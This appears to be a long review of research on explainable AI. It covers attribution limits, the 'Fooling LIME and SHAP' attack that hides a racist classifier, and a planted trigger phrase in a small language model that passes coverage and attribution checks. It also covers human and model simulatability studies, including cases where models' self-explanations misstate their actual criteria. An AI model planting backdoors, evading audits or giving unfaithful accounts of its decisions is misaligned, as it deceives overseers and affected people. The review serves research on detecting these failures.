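With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each run has a 40% chance of finding the effect, so five runs find it 92% of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, and a similar question about ten features together takes roughly 20,000 runs. The test also needs a known limit L, because without one the model could have a narrow spike between the values tried. Under these conditions the repair works, but the applicant gets her answer by trying out the change, without using the attribution.

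Attributions are more useful when the user already knows that the model is simple. Lundberg and Lee show that when a model is a weighted sum of independent features, a feature's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its value and its mean. If the applicant knows that the bank's model is a straight line, she can divide her score of 0.25 by 0.75 − 0.5 to get a slope of 1, which leaves f as the only candidate.

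*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives a general definition of an *informative* explanation. Among the models that the user considers possible and that give the observed output, some would also give the observed explanation. The explanation is informative if keeping only those models reduces the ways in which the model could behave on other cases. SHAP is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited size but informative about shallow ones. Gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general, but informative if the function's slope and curvature are small. Counterfactuals are informative if there is a limit on how fast the output can change. For complex models, collecting any finite number of explanations does not make them informative.

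Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model can have useful explanations of this kind for all cases only if it is simple. If true, this would be a problem for post-hoc explanation, which is attractive mainly because it can be applied to models too complex to read. It would not be a problem for the additive pneumonia model, whose curves show the effect of every value of every feature.

Retraining creates a further difficulty when features are correlated, as income and debt-to-income ratio usually are, because two equally good models may rely on different features from such a pair. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that no ranking of the features can then reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging the scores of 25 or more models makes the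 ranking stable but leaves some features tied. The average also describes a group of models, while a bank uses only one of them. If retraining has changed what the model relies on, a faithful ranking ought to change too. An explanation of last year's model may therefore not hold for this year's, even if both have the same accuracy.

### Attributions built to mislead

A developer can exploit the gap between explanation and behaviour to hide what a system does. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed how in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, using the records of 6,172 defendants from a county in Florida. They built a classifier that labelled every African-American defendant high-risk and everybody else low-risk. They then wrapped it in a program that sent real defendants' records to the racist classifier and all other inputs to a harmless one that used an irrelevant feature.

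The trick works because SHAP, like LIME, runs the model on artificial cases. LIME's cases contain random noise, and the usual version of SHAP combines values from different people without checking whether the combination is realistic. Many of these cases look nothing like real defendants, so Slack and colleagues could train an ordinary classifier to recognize them.

LIME ranked the irrelevant feature first for every defendant in the test set, and SHAP ranked it first for 84% of them. When the harmless classifier used two irrelevant features, the attack displaced race from first place in SHAP's ranking for only 67%. The attack worked less well on SHAP because SHAP's scores have to add up to the output, which tends to spread them over several features. The attack on SHAP also had a drawback, since the wrapped model gave the same output as the racist classifier for only 91% of the test defendants.

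Later work has extended the attack and tried to defend against it. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a related weakness of gradient-based explanations of image classifiers is that a nearly invisible change to an image can drastically alter the attributions but barely change the prediction. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reviews research on "fairwashing", in which a company gives fair-looking explanations for an unfair model. A company can do this even when the model's predictions are public, if the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations. *SHLIME* (2025) repeated the experiment with the Florida records and found that some combinations of LIME and SHAP detect the hidden bias better than either method alone.

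An auditor had a simpler defence all along, which was to count the classifier's decisions by race.

### Failures that tests of outputs miss

However, counting decisions is not always enough. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) prove in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* that two models can match on every measure computed from test cases, right answers and the models' outputs, yet behave very differently in use. These measures include accuracy, calibration (whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right) and coverage (how often a set of likely answers contains the right one).

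The construction uses two models that are identical except that one ignores a particular input and the other gives it a large weight W. This input is zero in every test case, so the models' test outputs all match. In use, the input is sometimes 1, and the second model's score then jumps by W.

Suppose the additive pneumonia model had an extra box for patients transferred from another hospital, with a weight of −8. If nobody in the test records had been transferred, testing on those records could not reveal the box's effect. Ticking it for the feverish 86-year-old would lower her total from −0.85 to −8.85 and her risk from about 30% to about one in 7,000.

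Shakhovska and colleagues checked the construction on artificial data, using a weight of 8. In testing, both models had an accuracy of 0.824, a coverage of 0.882 and a calibration error of 0.020. When the dormant input became active, the sound model's accuracy stayed at 0.824, while the other's fell to 0.409. A second theorem covers inputs that are almost always close to zero. In that case, the two models' test results differ slightly, and the difference shrinks to zero as the input approaches complete dormancy.

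The theorem shows that a model can contain such an input, but Shakhovska and colleagues do not claim that models in use typically do. It also covers only tests on cases like those already collected. A tester who ticked the box would find the fault immediately, without looking inside the model. Trying every box is feasible for a form with 47 boxes, but trying every input is not feasible for a language model if the dormant input could be any phrase.

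### What an explanation would have to show

The explanation in this theorem is the model's sensitivity to each input, including inputs that never vary in the test data. For a weighted sum, these sensitivities are the weights, so anyone who read them would see the −8. Shakhovska and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean the agreement between the sensitivities and a reference profile. In their artificial example, fidelity drops from 1 to 0.19. Fidelity here differs from faithfulness in the usual sense, because the weights describe the compromised model perfectly. Low fidelity means that the model has departed from the reference, so someone must already have a sound model to compare it with, or know enough to recognize a suspicious weight.

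SHAP would not reveal the −8 if the bank or hospital applied it to the old records. It builds artificial cases by combining values from those records, where the box is always empty, so it never runs either model with the box ticked and gives the box a score of zero in both. This connects the two theorems, because test results can hide a dangerous mechanism, and many explanations are summaries of a model's outputs that can miss it too. Even sensitivities can miss the fault in a more complicated model. For example, if a network responds to an input only when that input exceeds one half, its slope is zero when the input is zero.

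Shakhovska and colleagues want developers to check predictions and explanations together. Their *competence envelope* is the set of operating conditions in which both pass. They tried it on a model that predicts which messages on the Telegram network people will forward most. The model passed on predictions if its coverage was at least 0.88, and on explanations if its attributions had moved no more than 0.20 from a reference profile. The results for a model trained on January's messages included these:

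| Month of testing | Training messages | Coverage | Change in attributions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4,000 | 0.953 | 0.128 | 0.867 |
| January | 300 | 0.906 | 0.330 | 0.724 |
| May | 4,000 | 0.810 | 0.128 | 0.663 |
| May | 300 | 0.843 | 0.330 | 0.610 |

Only the conditions in the top row lie inside the envelope. With 300 training messages in January, the model passes the coverage check but fails the attribution check on its explanations, which Shakhovska and colleagues take as evidence that both checks are necessary. But its accuracy is also much lower, so an ordinary test would have revealed the problem. The attribution check does not detect the decline between January and May, because it depends on how the model was trained and not on the messages it later receives.

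A deliberate attack tests the idea better. Shakhovska and colleagues planted a rare cue in some of the training messages so that an attacker could later make the model predict heavy forwarding by adding the cue to any message. At the highest dose, the attack succeeded 88% of the time. Coverage stayed at 0.90, and accuracy on similarly altered messages rose from 0.73 to 0.89. The attribution measure rose from 0.10 to 0.18 as the attack grew stronger but stayed below the limit of 0.20, so the model would have passed both checks.

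They then planted a trigger phrase in a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The attack worked almost every time once a fifth of the training texts in one class contained the phrase, and coverage on clean texts hardly changed. The attributions didn't reveal the trigger either, because the researchers computed them on texts without it.

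## Experiments in which people predict a model's output

The impossibility theorems describe the worst case. A loan applicant who reads an attribution also knows something about loans and may have seen the model's other decisions, so she might still predict its output quite well. Experiments can settle this, but they are rare. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) cites an estimate that fewer than 1% of papers on explainable AI test their explanations with people.

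### Two designs and their controls

Most of these experiments use forward or counterfactual simulation. In a forward test of the pneumonia model, people might practise on some patients' cases and then predict the model's output for a new patient. In a counterfactual test, they might see the output for the 86-year-old and predict what it would be without her fever.

Both designs can easily make an explanation look more useful than it is. A LIME explanation includes the predicted probability, so a participant who can see the explanation while answering can read off the answer. Hase and Bansal point to three earlier studies that asked people to predict the model's output on the same cases that the explanations were about. In their own forward test, people see explanations only for the practice cases, and in their counterfactual test, only for the original version of each case. Hase and Bansal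 also require an answer for every case, because an explanation that covers very few cases may look excellent if people can skip the difficult ones.

These experiments need a comparison group that gets no explanations, because people learn a lot about a model just by watching it. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) had people predict how a network would sort leaves into two plant families. Those who saw only the practice images and the network's answers were right about 75% of the time. If a group given explanations had also scored 75%, it would have easily beaten chance, but the explanations would have contributed nothing. A second comparison group saw heatmaps unrelated to the network, in case any extra picture makes people pay more attention.

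### Film reviews and incomes

Hase and Bansal asked 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics to predict the outputs of neural networks. One network classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. Another predicted from personal records whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year. The students first predicted the outputs without explanations, then received explanations and predicted the same outputs again.

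The students saw five kinds of explanation. Besides LIME, they saw Anchor, which gives a condition under which the output rarely changes, such as the presence of a certain word. A prototype explanation shows the known case that the model treats as most similar to the input. A decision-boundary explanation lists a few edits that would change the output. A composite explanation combines the other four.

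Without explanations, the students correctly predicted the model's output for 63% of the reviews and 71% of the incomes. The table shows the change in their accuracy, in percentage points, once they had explanations, first by type of data and then by type of test.

| Explanation | Reviews | Incomes | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
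| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these 20 changes, those for LIME on incomes and for prototypes in counterfactual tests, are statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the explanations help, because about one comparison in 20 would pass the usual threshold even if no explanation had any effect. The 20 comparisons also come from the same 2,166 answers, divided in two ways. But the study was too small to show that the other explanations are useless. Even for LIME on incomes, the plausible gain ranges from 2 to 20 points.

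Colin and colleagues object that every student did the round without explanations first, so some of the improvement may come from practice. If so, the explanations helped even less than the table suggests. Forgetting, on the other hand, may have reduced the measured improvement, because students could not look back at the practice cases during the forward test, and some reported trouble remembering what they had learned.

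In one of the failures, the network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The students had to predict its output for a garbled version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", which it rated as negative. With explanations, only 7 of 13 answers were right. Anchor's condition for a positive output was the word "bittersweet", which didn't help because the garbled version lacks that word. LIME listed five words with tiny weights, so nobody could have guessed from them that replacing three of the five would change the output.

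The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that these ratings predicted correct answers. Students rated the composite among the highest, yet it raised their accuracy on the income data by only 0.3 percentage points.

### Where the model looked and what it saw

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed their attention checks. Each person took part in only one condition, which removes the practice problem. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new images. Most groups also saw heatmaps while studying, but no group saw them while predicting. The heatmaps were made by one of six attribution methods and highlighted the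 regions that counted for each answer.

Besides the leaves, there were two tasks with animals. One network distinguished huskies from wolves, but it had learned from biased photos and went by the background, such as snow or grass. The other was a standard image network that often confuses red foxes with kit foxes. In both animal tasks, the network was wrong about half the images, so participants could not succeed just by recognizing the animal. These are the percentages of correct predictions, averaged over the three rounds:

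| Task | No heatmap | Unrelated heatmap | Best method | Worst method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62 | 59 | 82 | 66 |
| Leaves | 75 | 77 | 85 | 80 |
| Foxes | 60 | 56 | 60 | 54 |

Grad-CAM, a method that produces coarse heatmaps, led to the 20-point gain on huskies and wolves, the clearest success for any explanation in these experiments. On foxes, it had the lowest score of all, although no method differed significantly from having no heatmap. A developer who chose a method because it revealed the model's reliance on snow would have had no reason to expect it to help with foxes.

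Colin and colleagues tested two possible reasons for this. The first was unfaithfulness, which they measured by removing the pixels that a heatmap ranked highest and recording how far the network's score fell. The fox heatmaps were about as faithful as the others, and on the other two tasks, some of the most faithful methods were among the least useful. The second was complexity, which they estimated from how well a heatmap compresses as an image file. Simpler heatmaps helped more with huskies and wolves, but the fox heatmaps were not unusually complex.

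Colin and colleagues favour the explanation that a heatmap shows which part of an image influenced the network, but not which feature of that part mattered. If the heatmap highlights the snow behind a husky, people immediately understand. If it highlights a fox's ear, the network may have responded to the ear's shape, size or colour, and both kinds of fox have ears. The researchers therefore measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The more similar the regions were, the less the heatmaps helped, and the fox regions were very similar with every heatmap method. This explanation fits the results much better than the other two, but it rests on only three tasks, which differ in many other ways.

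### When people cannot solve the task themselves

Another drawback of using images in this kind of research is that people are good at interpreting them without help. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, mention an earlier study in which participants often succeeded even though the heatmaps highlighted the wrong places. The researchers therefore designed a task in which neither knowledge nor intuition would help. Their 200 participants saw artificial line graphs, each with a highlighted stretch, and predicted whether a simulated AI would label each graph A or B. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback and were tested on 20 without it.

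The researchers had written the AI's rule, so they knew which stretch of each graph mattered. The highlighting overlapped with that stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. People predicted less accurately at 70% than at 100%, and no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Poorer highlighting mainly reduced the number of people who worked out the rule, rather than lowering everyone's accuracy by the same amount.

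Even with perfect highlighting, only some participants predicted well above chance. An explanation can therefore be completely faithful and still fail because people don't understand it. The experiment had no group without highlighting, so it doesn't measure how much the highlighting helped overall.

Some participants predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when Baer and colleagues asked what the AI had used. They presumably relied on another feature that happened to appear with the real pattern, and they would fail on graphs where only one of the two appeared. A good simulation score is therefore evidence only about cases like those in the test. People's ratings of their own understanding could not replace the test, because they matched accuracy only in the group with perfect highlighting, and users of a real model rarely know whether its highlighting is perfect.

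### Newer explanations of image models

Many recent image models have built-in explanations. A part-based model classifies a bird by comparing regions such as the head and wings with examples it has learned, and outputs a score for how much each part contributed. Tomczyk and colleagues found that these scores are often misleading. When they painted over a part in a uniform colour, its score in five existing models was still 66% to 86% of the original, because the networks had mixed in information from the rest of the image.

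The new model processes each part separately. The correlation between a part's reported contribution and the effect of removing it is 0.94, compared with at most 0.34 for the competing methods. In a pilot study, 33 people saw a photo of a bird with four explanations, each giving the evidence for a different species, and chose one. Their choice matched the new model's 51.5% of the time, compared with 46.5% and 33.3% for two older part-based models and 38.4% for Grad-CAM.

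Each percentage comes from 99 answers, so the new model led its closest rival by only five answers. That rival's reports had a correlation of only 0.11 with the real effects. A very large improvement in faithfulness came with a small and uncertain improvement in prediction, much as one would expect from Colin and colleagues' results. The pilot had no group without explanations. The researchers asked people to pick the bird's true species and checked afterwards whether the answer matched the model's.

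Other recent studies have similar gaps. *EPIC* (2025), which explains image classifiers with typical examples of parts, compares its participants with random guessing, but people who saw no explanations did better than random guessing on Colin and colleagues' leaf images. In *DisParQ* (2026), 120 people looked at a concept that a model had learned and chose the matching region of a new image. This tests whether people can read the explanation, but not whether they can predict the model's output.

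*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of a simulated racing car, compared two groups of 25 people. One group saw images of typical situations for each of the car's actions, and the other learned only that the car had trained on millions of simulations. The images reportedly helped people anticipate failures without making them more confident overall. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited to 50 people and one racing game.

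The newer studies therefore support much the same conclusion as the earlier ones. Explanations sometimes help people predict the output of an image or table model, but nobody can yet say reliably in advance when they will. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, people predicted a language model's answers better after reading its explanations, though those explanations raise other problems. Because human studies are hard to scale up, researchers have also begun to replace the participants with language models. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), these models can make their predictions without using the explanation.

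### A model that people could predict but not correct

Predicting a model's output is useful for safety mainly if it helps people notice when the output is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) measured both abilities in four experiments with 3,800 people on Mechanical Turk. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and essentially the same predictions, but the model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its formula or a black box.

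The two-feature formula was simple enough to work out by hand:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. Those with a model guessed what it would predict for each apartment, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. As expected, people who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions best. People who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, behind even those who saw a black box.

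The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, which the formula handles badly. One, invented for the experiment, had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula values it far too highly, at $1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000. People who could see a formula corrected this error less than people who saw a black box. The other was a real apartment with two bathrooms that sold for $649,000, and the two-feature model valued it at $1,190,000. People with no model estimated its price more accurately than people with one, although the model helped a great deal on ordinary apartments.

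A second experiment, with prices closer to the American median, had the same results. In the third, people estimated all the prices before they heard about the model. Those who then saw a formula corrected the errors as well as the others did. In the fourth, the disadvantage returned, but it largely disappeared when people saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

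Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest anchoring as one of two causes. Somebody who has just worked out that the model will predict $1.5 million has that figure in mind when she estimates the price herself. People with a black box tended to assume that the model would adjust for the odd layout, so they guessed that it would predict a lower price and started their own estimates from there. However, the disadvantage remained in the fourth experiment, which left out the guessing step, so this kind of anchoring cannot fully explain it.

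The other suggested cause is information overload, in which the details of the formula distract people from the apartment. This would explain why a warning helps. But the fourth experiment used only the two-feature formula, which has three numbers, and that seems too few to overload people. They may instead have found the formula convincing because they understood it. The warning's effect doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because the warning also told people to take the unusual layout into account.

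In a pilot for the third experiment, people who had learned the two-feature formula gave price estimates closer to the model's even before they saw its prediction for that apartment. They had apparently adopted the formula as their own. Supervisors who have adopted a model's method in this way may be worse at catching its mistakes.

It is unclear how far this applies outside the laboratory. The participants were laypeople who received a flat fee of $1.00 to $2.50, so they lost no money if they made a bad estimate. Someone about to spend $1.5 million on a one-bedroom apartment would probably check how many bathrooms it had. Colin and colleagues paid participants $1.40 for five to eight minutes' work, and Hase and Bansal paid their student participants by the hour. None of these experiments meets Miller's condition that participants must face a risk and know about it. Experts with more time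 and more to lose might benefit more from the same explanations.

The researchers' own work gives some reason to think so. To find apartments the model would misprice, they read its formula, noticed that each extra bathroom added $350,000 to the predicted price, and looked for apartments with unusually many bathrooms. They point out that this would have been harder with a black box.

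## Experiments on language models' explanations of their own answers

The simplest apartment model had a formula with three numbers. Nobody can write such a formula for a language model, but anyone can ask the model why it gave an answer. This self-explanation may not describe what produced the answer, but researchers can still test whether it helps an observer predict the model's answer to a similar question. The observers are usually other language models, which can process thousands of cases.

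### How much an explanation adds

The *simulatability gain* is an observer's accuracy with the explanation minus the accuracy without it. An observer who is already right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 percentage points, however good the explanation is. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

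If the observer's accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the normalized gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. With the explanation, the observer makes 21 errors in 100 cases instead of 30, which is 30% fewer. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanation did not help, and a negative gain means it made predictions worse. The measure becomes unstable when the observer is almost always right without the explanation. At a starting accuracy of 0.98, one more correct case in 100 produces a normalized gain of 0.50.

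Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, each with two possible answers. Most questions described a person and asked the model to predict something about them, such as whether they had heart disease or whether they would soon leave their job. Both people in a pair came from the same dataset and differed in at most two features. Using people from the dataset avoided impossible cases, such as a patient in her thirties who went through menopause at 40 or later. The remaining pairs were moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. Five language models saw both questions and the tested model's answer to the first, then predicted its answer to the second. They did this once with the tested model's explanation of its first answer and once without it.

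Explanations from all 18 models helped. The gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the normalized gains from 11% to 37%. These are some of the results, averaged over the five predictors:

| Model explaining itself | Accuracy without (%) | Accuracy with (%) | Gain (points) | Normalized gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 3.8 | 11.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4 | 81.2 | 10.8 | 36.5 |
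| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 9.6 | 34.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 7.4 | 28.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 8.1 | 28.4 |

Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored highest. Larger Qwen models gave better explanations of their own answers than smaller ones, but Mayne and colleagues found no such trend among the commercial models.

Even with the best explanations, the predictors were wrong about more than one answer in six. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because a model may give different answers to the same question. A predictor that always predicted Qwen 3 32B's most common answer would reach a normalized gain of 77.8%, compared with the 35.6% reached using the model's explanations.

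The normalized gain also varied widely between tasks. It was 42.8% for diabetes and only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%, meaning that predictors did worse with its explanations than without them.

The benefit also depends on which model reads the explanation. Explanations raised the accuracy of the best predictor, Gemini 3 Flash, from 79.4% to 84.2%, and that of the worst, Qwen 3 32B, from 65.0% to 76.9%. They helped partly by reducing false predictions of change. When the tested model gave the same answer to both questions, Qwen 3 32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without the explanation and 20.4% with it. More capable predictors make this error less often, so the gain in percentage points may shrink as predictors improve.

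### Knowledge of this model or of models in general

Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible explanation would have helped as much by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in all five families. The advantage was largest for the GPT-5 family, with a normalized gain of 35.9% from its own explanations and 31.7% from other models'. It was smallest for Gemma 3, with 35.0% from its own and 33.2% from other models'.

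Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage is well supported statistically, but by these figures the substitutes provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit. The predictors mostly learned why a language model might give this answer, and learned little that was specific to the model being explained.

An explanation can still help people predict a model's other answers. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a certain saleswoman would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed that she had been there for two years at most, while Sonnet's stressed that her pay was low for her age and education. The second employee in the pair had a postgraduate degree and had been at the company for three to five years. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly guessed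 each model's answer about the second employee when they read that model's own explanation, and guessed wrong when they read the other model's.

### Explanations that mislead every reader

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. Among the models they report figures for, the rate was 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model. These figures include any cases that the predictors would also have got wrong without the explanation, so they overstate how often the explanation caused the errors.

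One example is a dilemma about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. If it continues straight, it will hit a barrier and kill the four men inside. If it swerves, it will kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that keeping to the current course is generally better than swerving into pedestrians. In the second question, with the women in the car and the men on the crossing, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve.

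Anyone who believed the explanation would have expected the car to go straight on again and had no reason to suspect that the victims' sex mattered. Each model answered each question only once, so chance may have played a part. But Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices and also justified the first with a principle against active harm.

In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white manager who had never married earned more than $50,000. Its explanation cited mainly her occupation and did not mention race or marital status. But it predicted that an otherwise identical manager who was black and divorced did not earn that much. Because both race and marital status differed, we cannot tell from this pair which one changed the prediction. Across the income questions, highly misleading explanations were no more common when race or sex changed, but 1.6 times as common when education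 did. Mayne and colleagues infer that models mostly have trouble putting their criteria into words and are not hiding social bias. This may be true on average, but it would not reassure a lender whose contract with its customers rules out discrimination in every case.

The test measures only whether predictors can anticipate a model's answers, which were often wrong. GPT-5.2 averaged about 67% accuracy on the six tasks with known answers. Explanations gave predictors a gain of 11.9 points when the models' stated confidence was high and 4.5 points when it was low. Yet the high-confidence answers were, if anything, less likely to be right, with 57% correct compared with 68% of the rare low-confidence answers.

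### More confidence with hardly more accuracy

People may use explanations differently from language models. Pingjun Hong and Benjamin Roth tested both in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, using yes/no questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Human and model observers saw a question, a model's answer and a follow-up question, then predicted the model's answer to the follow-up. In a second phase, they also saw the model's explanation of its first answer.

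Explanations raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 as an observer by about 15 percentage points on average, and that of the weaker GPT-3.5 by about 31. But the models could decline to guess, and Hong and Roth counted every refusal as an error. In one comparison, explanations raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 66.0% to 80.9%, mainly by making it more willing to guess. It attempted 91.9% of the questions, up from 76.8%, while its accuracy on those it attempted rose only from 86.0% to 88.1%.

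The 28 human participants, all student volunteers, had to answer every question. Their accuracy in predicting GPT-4's answers rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them, a normalized gain of about 5%. This may overstate the effect, because the phase with explanations always came second, after participants had had some practice. Their average confidence on a scale from 1 to 5 rose from 3.21, just above "moderately confident", to 4.38, between "confident" and "very confident", although they were still wrong more than a third of the time.

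People predicted the model's answers least accurately when the follow-up question changed an assumption behind the original one. They predicted 36% of these answers correctly without explanations and 40% with them, both worse than tossing a coin. In one example, the model had answered that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley. The follow-up asked whether they could if somebody altered them to the size, shape and weight of pins. The explanation mentioned the dimensions and weight of pins, but also that Oscars are awards and that the game would damage them. It did not indicate which reason was decisive, so it could support either prediction.

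The gap between confidence and accuracy matters for safety because people decide whether to check something partly by how sure they feel. Suppose a hospital tells its nurses to ask for a second opinion whenever they are unsure how a system will respond to a change in a patient's condition. A nurse who reads an explanation and becomes as confident as these students will ask less often, although she is wrong almost as often as before, so more of her errors will go uncaught. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) similarly warns about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful.

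This danger is plausible, but the experiment did not directly test it, since the students had nothing to check and lost nothing by being wrong. The study was also small. Still, its results are a reason not to assume that the gains Mayne and colleagues found would carry over to people. On the questions that both had answered, the language model's predictions matched the students' only about 60% of the time, and random yes-or-no answers would match about half the time.

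### Simulators that solve the task themselves

A language model acting as the observer may not need explanations to predict another model's answers, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* by Antonin Poché and colleagues demonstrates. The observers studied texts that another model had classified, such as film reviews or short biographies, and then predicted its labels for new texts. Explanations accompanied only the texts they studied.

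The classifier had labelled half of the new texts wrongly, so a simulator that always gave the right label would score 50%. But on several datasets, simulators scored above 70% when they knew only the task and the class names, with no examples or explanations. Even a simulator that matched all of the classifier's correct labels would have to match 40% of its mistakes to score 70% (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). The simulators evidently misread many of the same texts in the same way.

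Explanations usually raised the simulator's score only slightly, and their quality made little difference. In a set of biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method's explanation linked the label "dentist" to words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another's gave "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as evidence against it. The simulator scored 71.2% with either. Explanations helped most clearly with emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulator was less able to predict answers without them.

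One remedy is to hide the class names, so that the simulator has to predict "Class 0" or "Class 1" and cannot simply classify the text. Poché and colleagues tested this remedy with a deliberately empty explanation that only names the class the classifier chose. This explanation adds nothing when the class names are visible, but when they are hidden it reveals, for example, that Class 0 means "surgeon", and the simulator can again classify the texts itself. The empty explanation scored higher than every genuine concept-based method in the comparison. A high score may therefore mean only that an explanation revealed the class names.

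Much of this criticism does not apply to Mayne and colleagues' results. They measured how much an explanation raised a predictor's accuracy above what it achieved without one, so the predictor got no credit for solving the task itself or for sharing the tested model's mistakes. If predictors had ignored the explanations, the gains would have been close to zero, but they were clearly positive. The design also made the explanations harder to ignore, because each one concerned a person almost identical to the one the predictor was asked about next. The experiments also did not hide class names, so the explanations could not leak them.

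But subtracting a baseline doesn't show why an explanation helps. The explanation may describe the tested model's criteria, supply general knowledge about the task, or just discourage the predictor from expecting a change. The comparison with other models' explanations suggests that the last two effects account for most of the gain. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants better predictions, but it weakens the case for calling the measure a test of faithfulness, as Mayne and colleagues do, because an explanation by a model that had no part in the decision can score almost as well.

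The simulators in Poché and colleagues' experiments had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. Larger simulators may make better use of explanations, but they may also be better at solving the task without them. Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the explained model's errors in the test and using tasks that a simulator cannot easily solve from prior knowledge.

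### Which kind of explanation helps most

The form of an explanation can matter as much as its source. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared self-explanations with feature attributions put into words. Three small models answered questions about passages from Wikipedia, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. These are the changes in the percentage of answers it predicted exactly:

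| Explanation | Lowest of three models | Highest of three models |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | +18.4 | +24.0 |
| Most influential sentence, in a fixed template | +9.9 | +16.9 |
| Justification written after the answer | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Most influential evidence, rewritten fluently | +1.7 | +2.4 |
| Most influential word or phrase, in a fixed template | −1.1 | +0.6 |

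A template that quoted the most influential sentence helped the predictor far more than the fluent justifications that models wrote after answering. Having a language model rewrite the attributed evidence helped very little, so poor readability was evidently not what limited the predictor.

Step-by-step reasoning has the best results, but this test may overstate its benefit. Both questions concern the same passage, and long reasoning about one can contain the answer to the other. In one of Hong and Roth's examples, the model reasoned that the passage does not mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the next question was when that office was founded. The predictor correctly expected the model to give no answer. One model's reasoning also helped to predict other models' answers. Llama 3's reasoning raised prediction accuracy by 24.0 points for Llama 3 and by an average of 18.2 points for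 the other two models.

The forms rank differently in other tests. In the experiment with yes/no questions, reasoning and later justifications were about equally useful to the language models. Mayne and colleagues found that Qwen models' explanations to users were more useful than their reasoning, which was more than five times as long. These results don't support recommending one form for all purposes. The best form may depend on whether the next question calls for facts from a passage or for the model's criteria.

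An observer could also look inside the model instead of asking it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would this change your answer?*, using odd behaviour found mostly in responses to real users' prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a line of code and stated that a function returned numbers from 2 to 9, when the actual range was 2 to 11. The function's inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses, down from 26.

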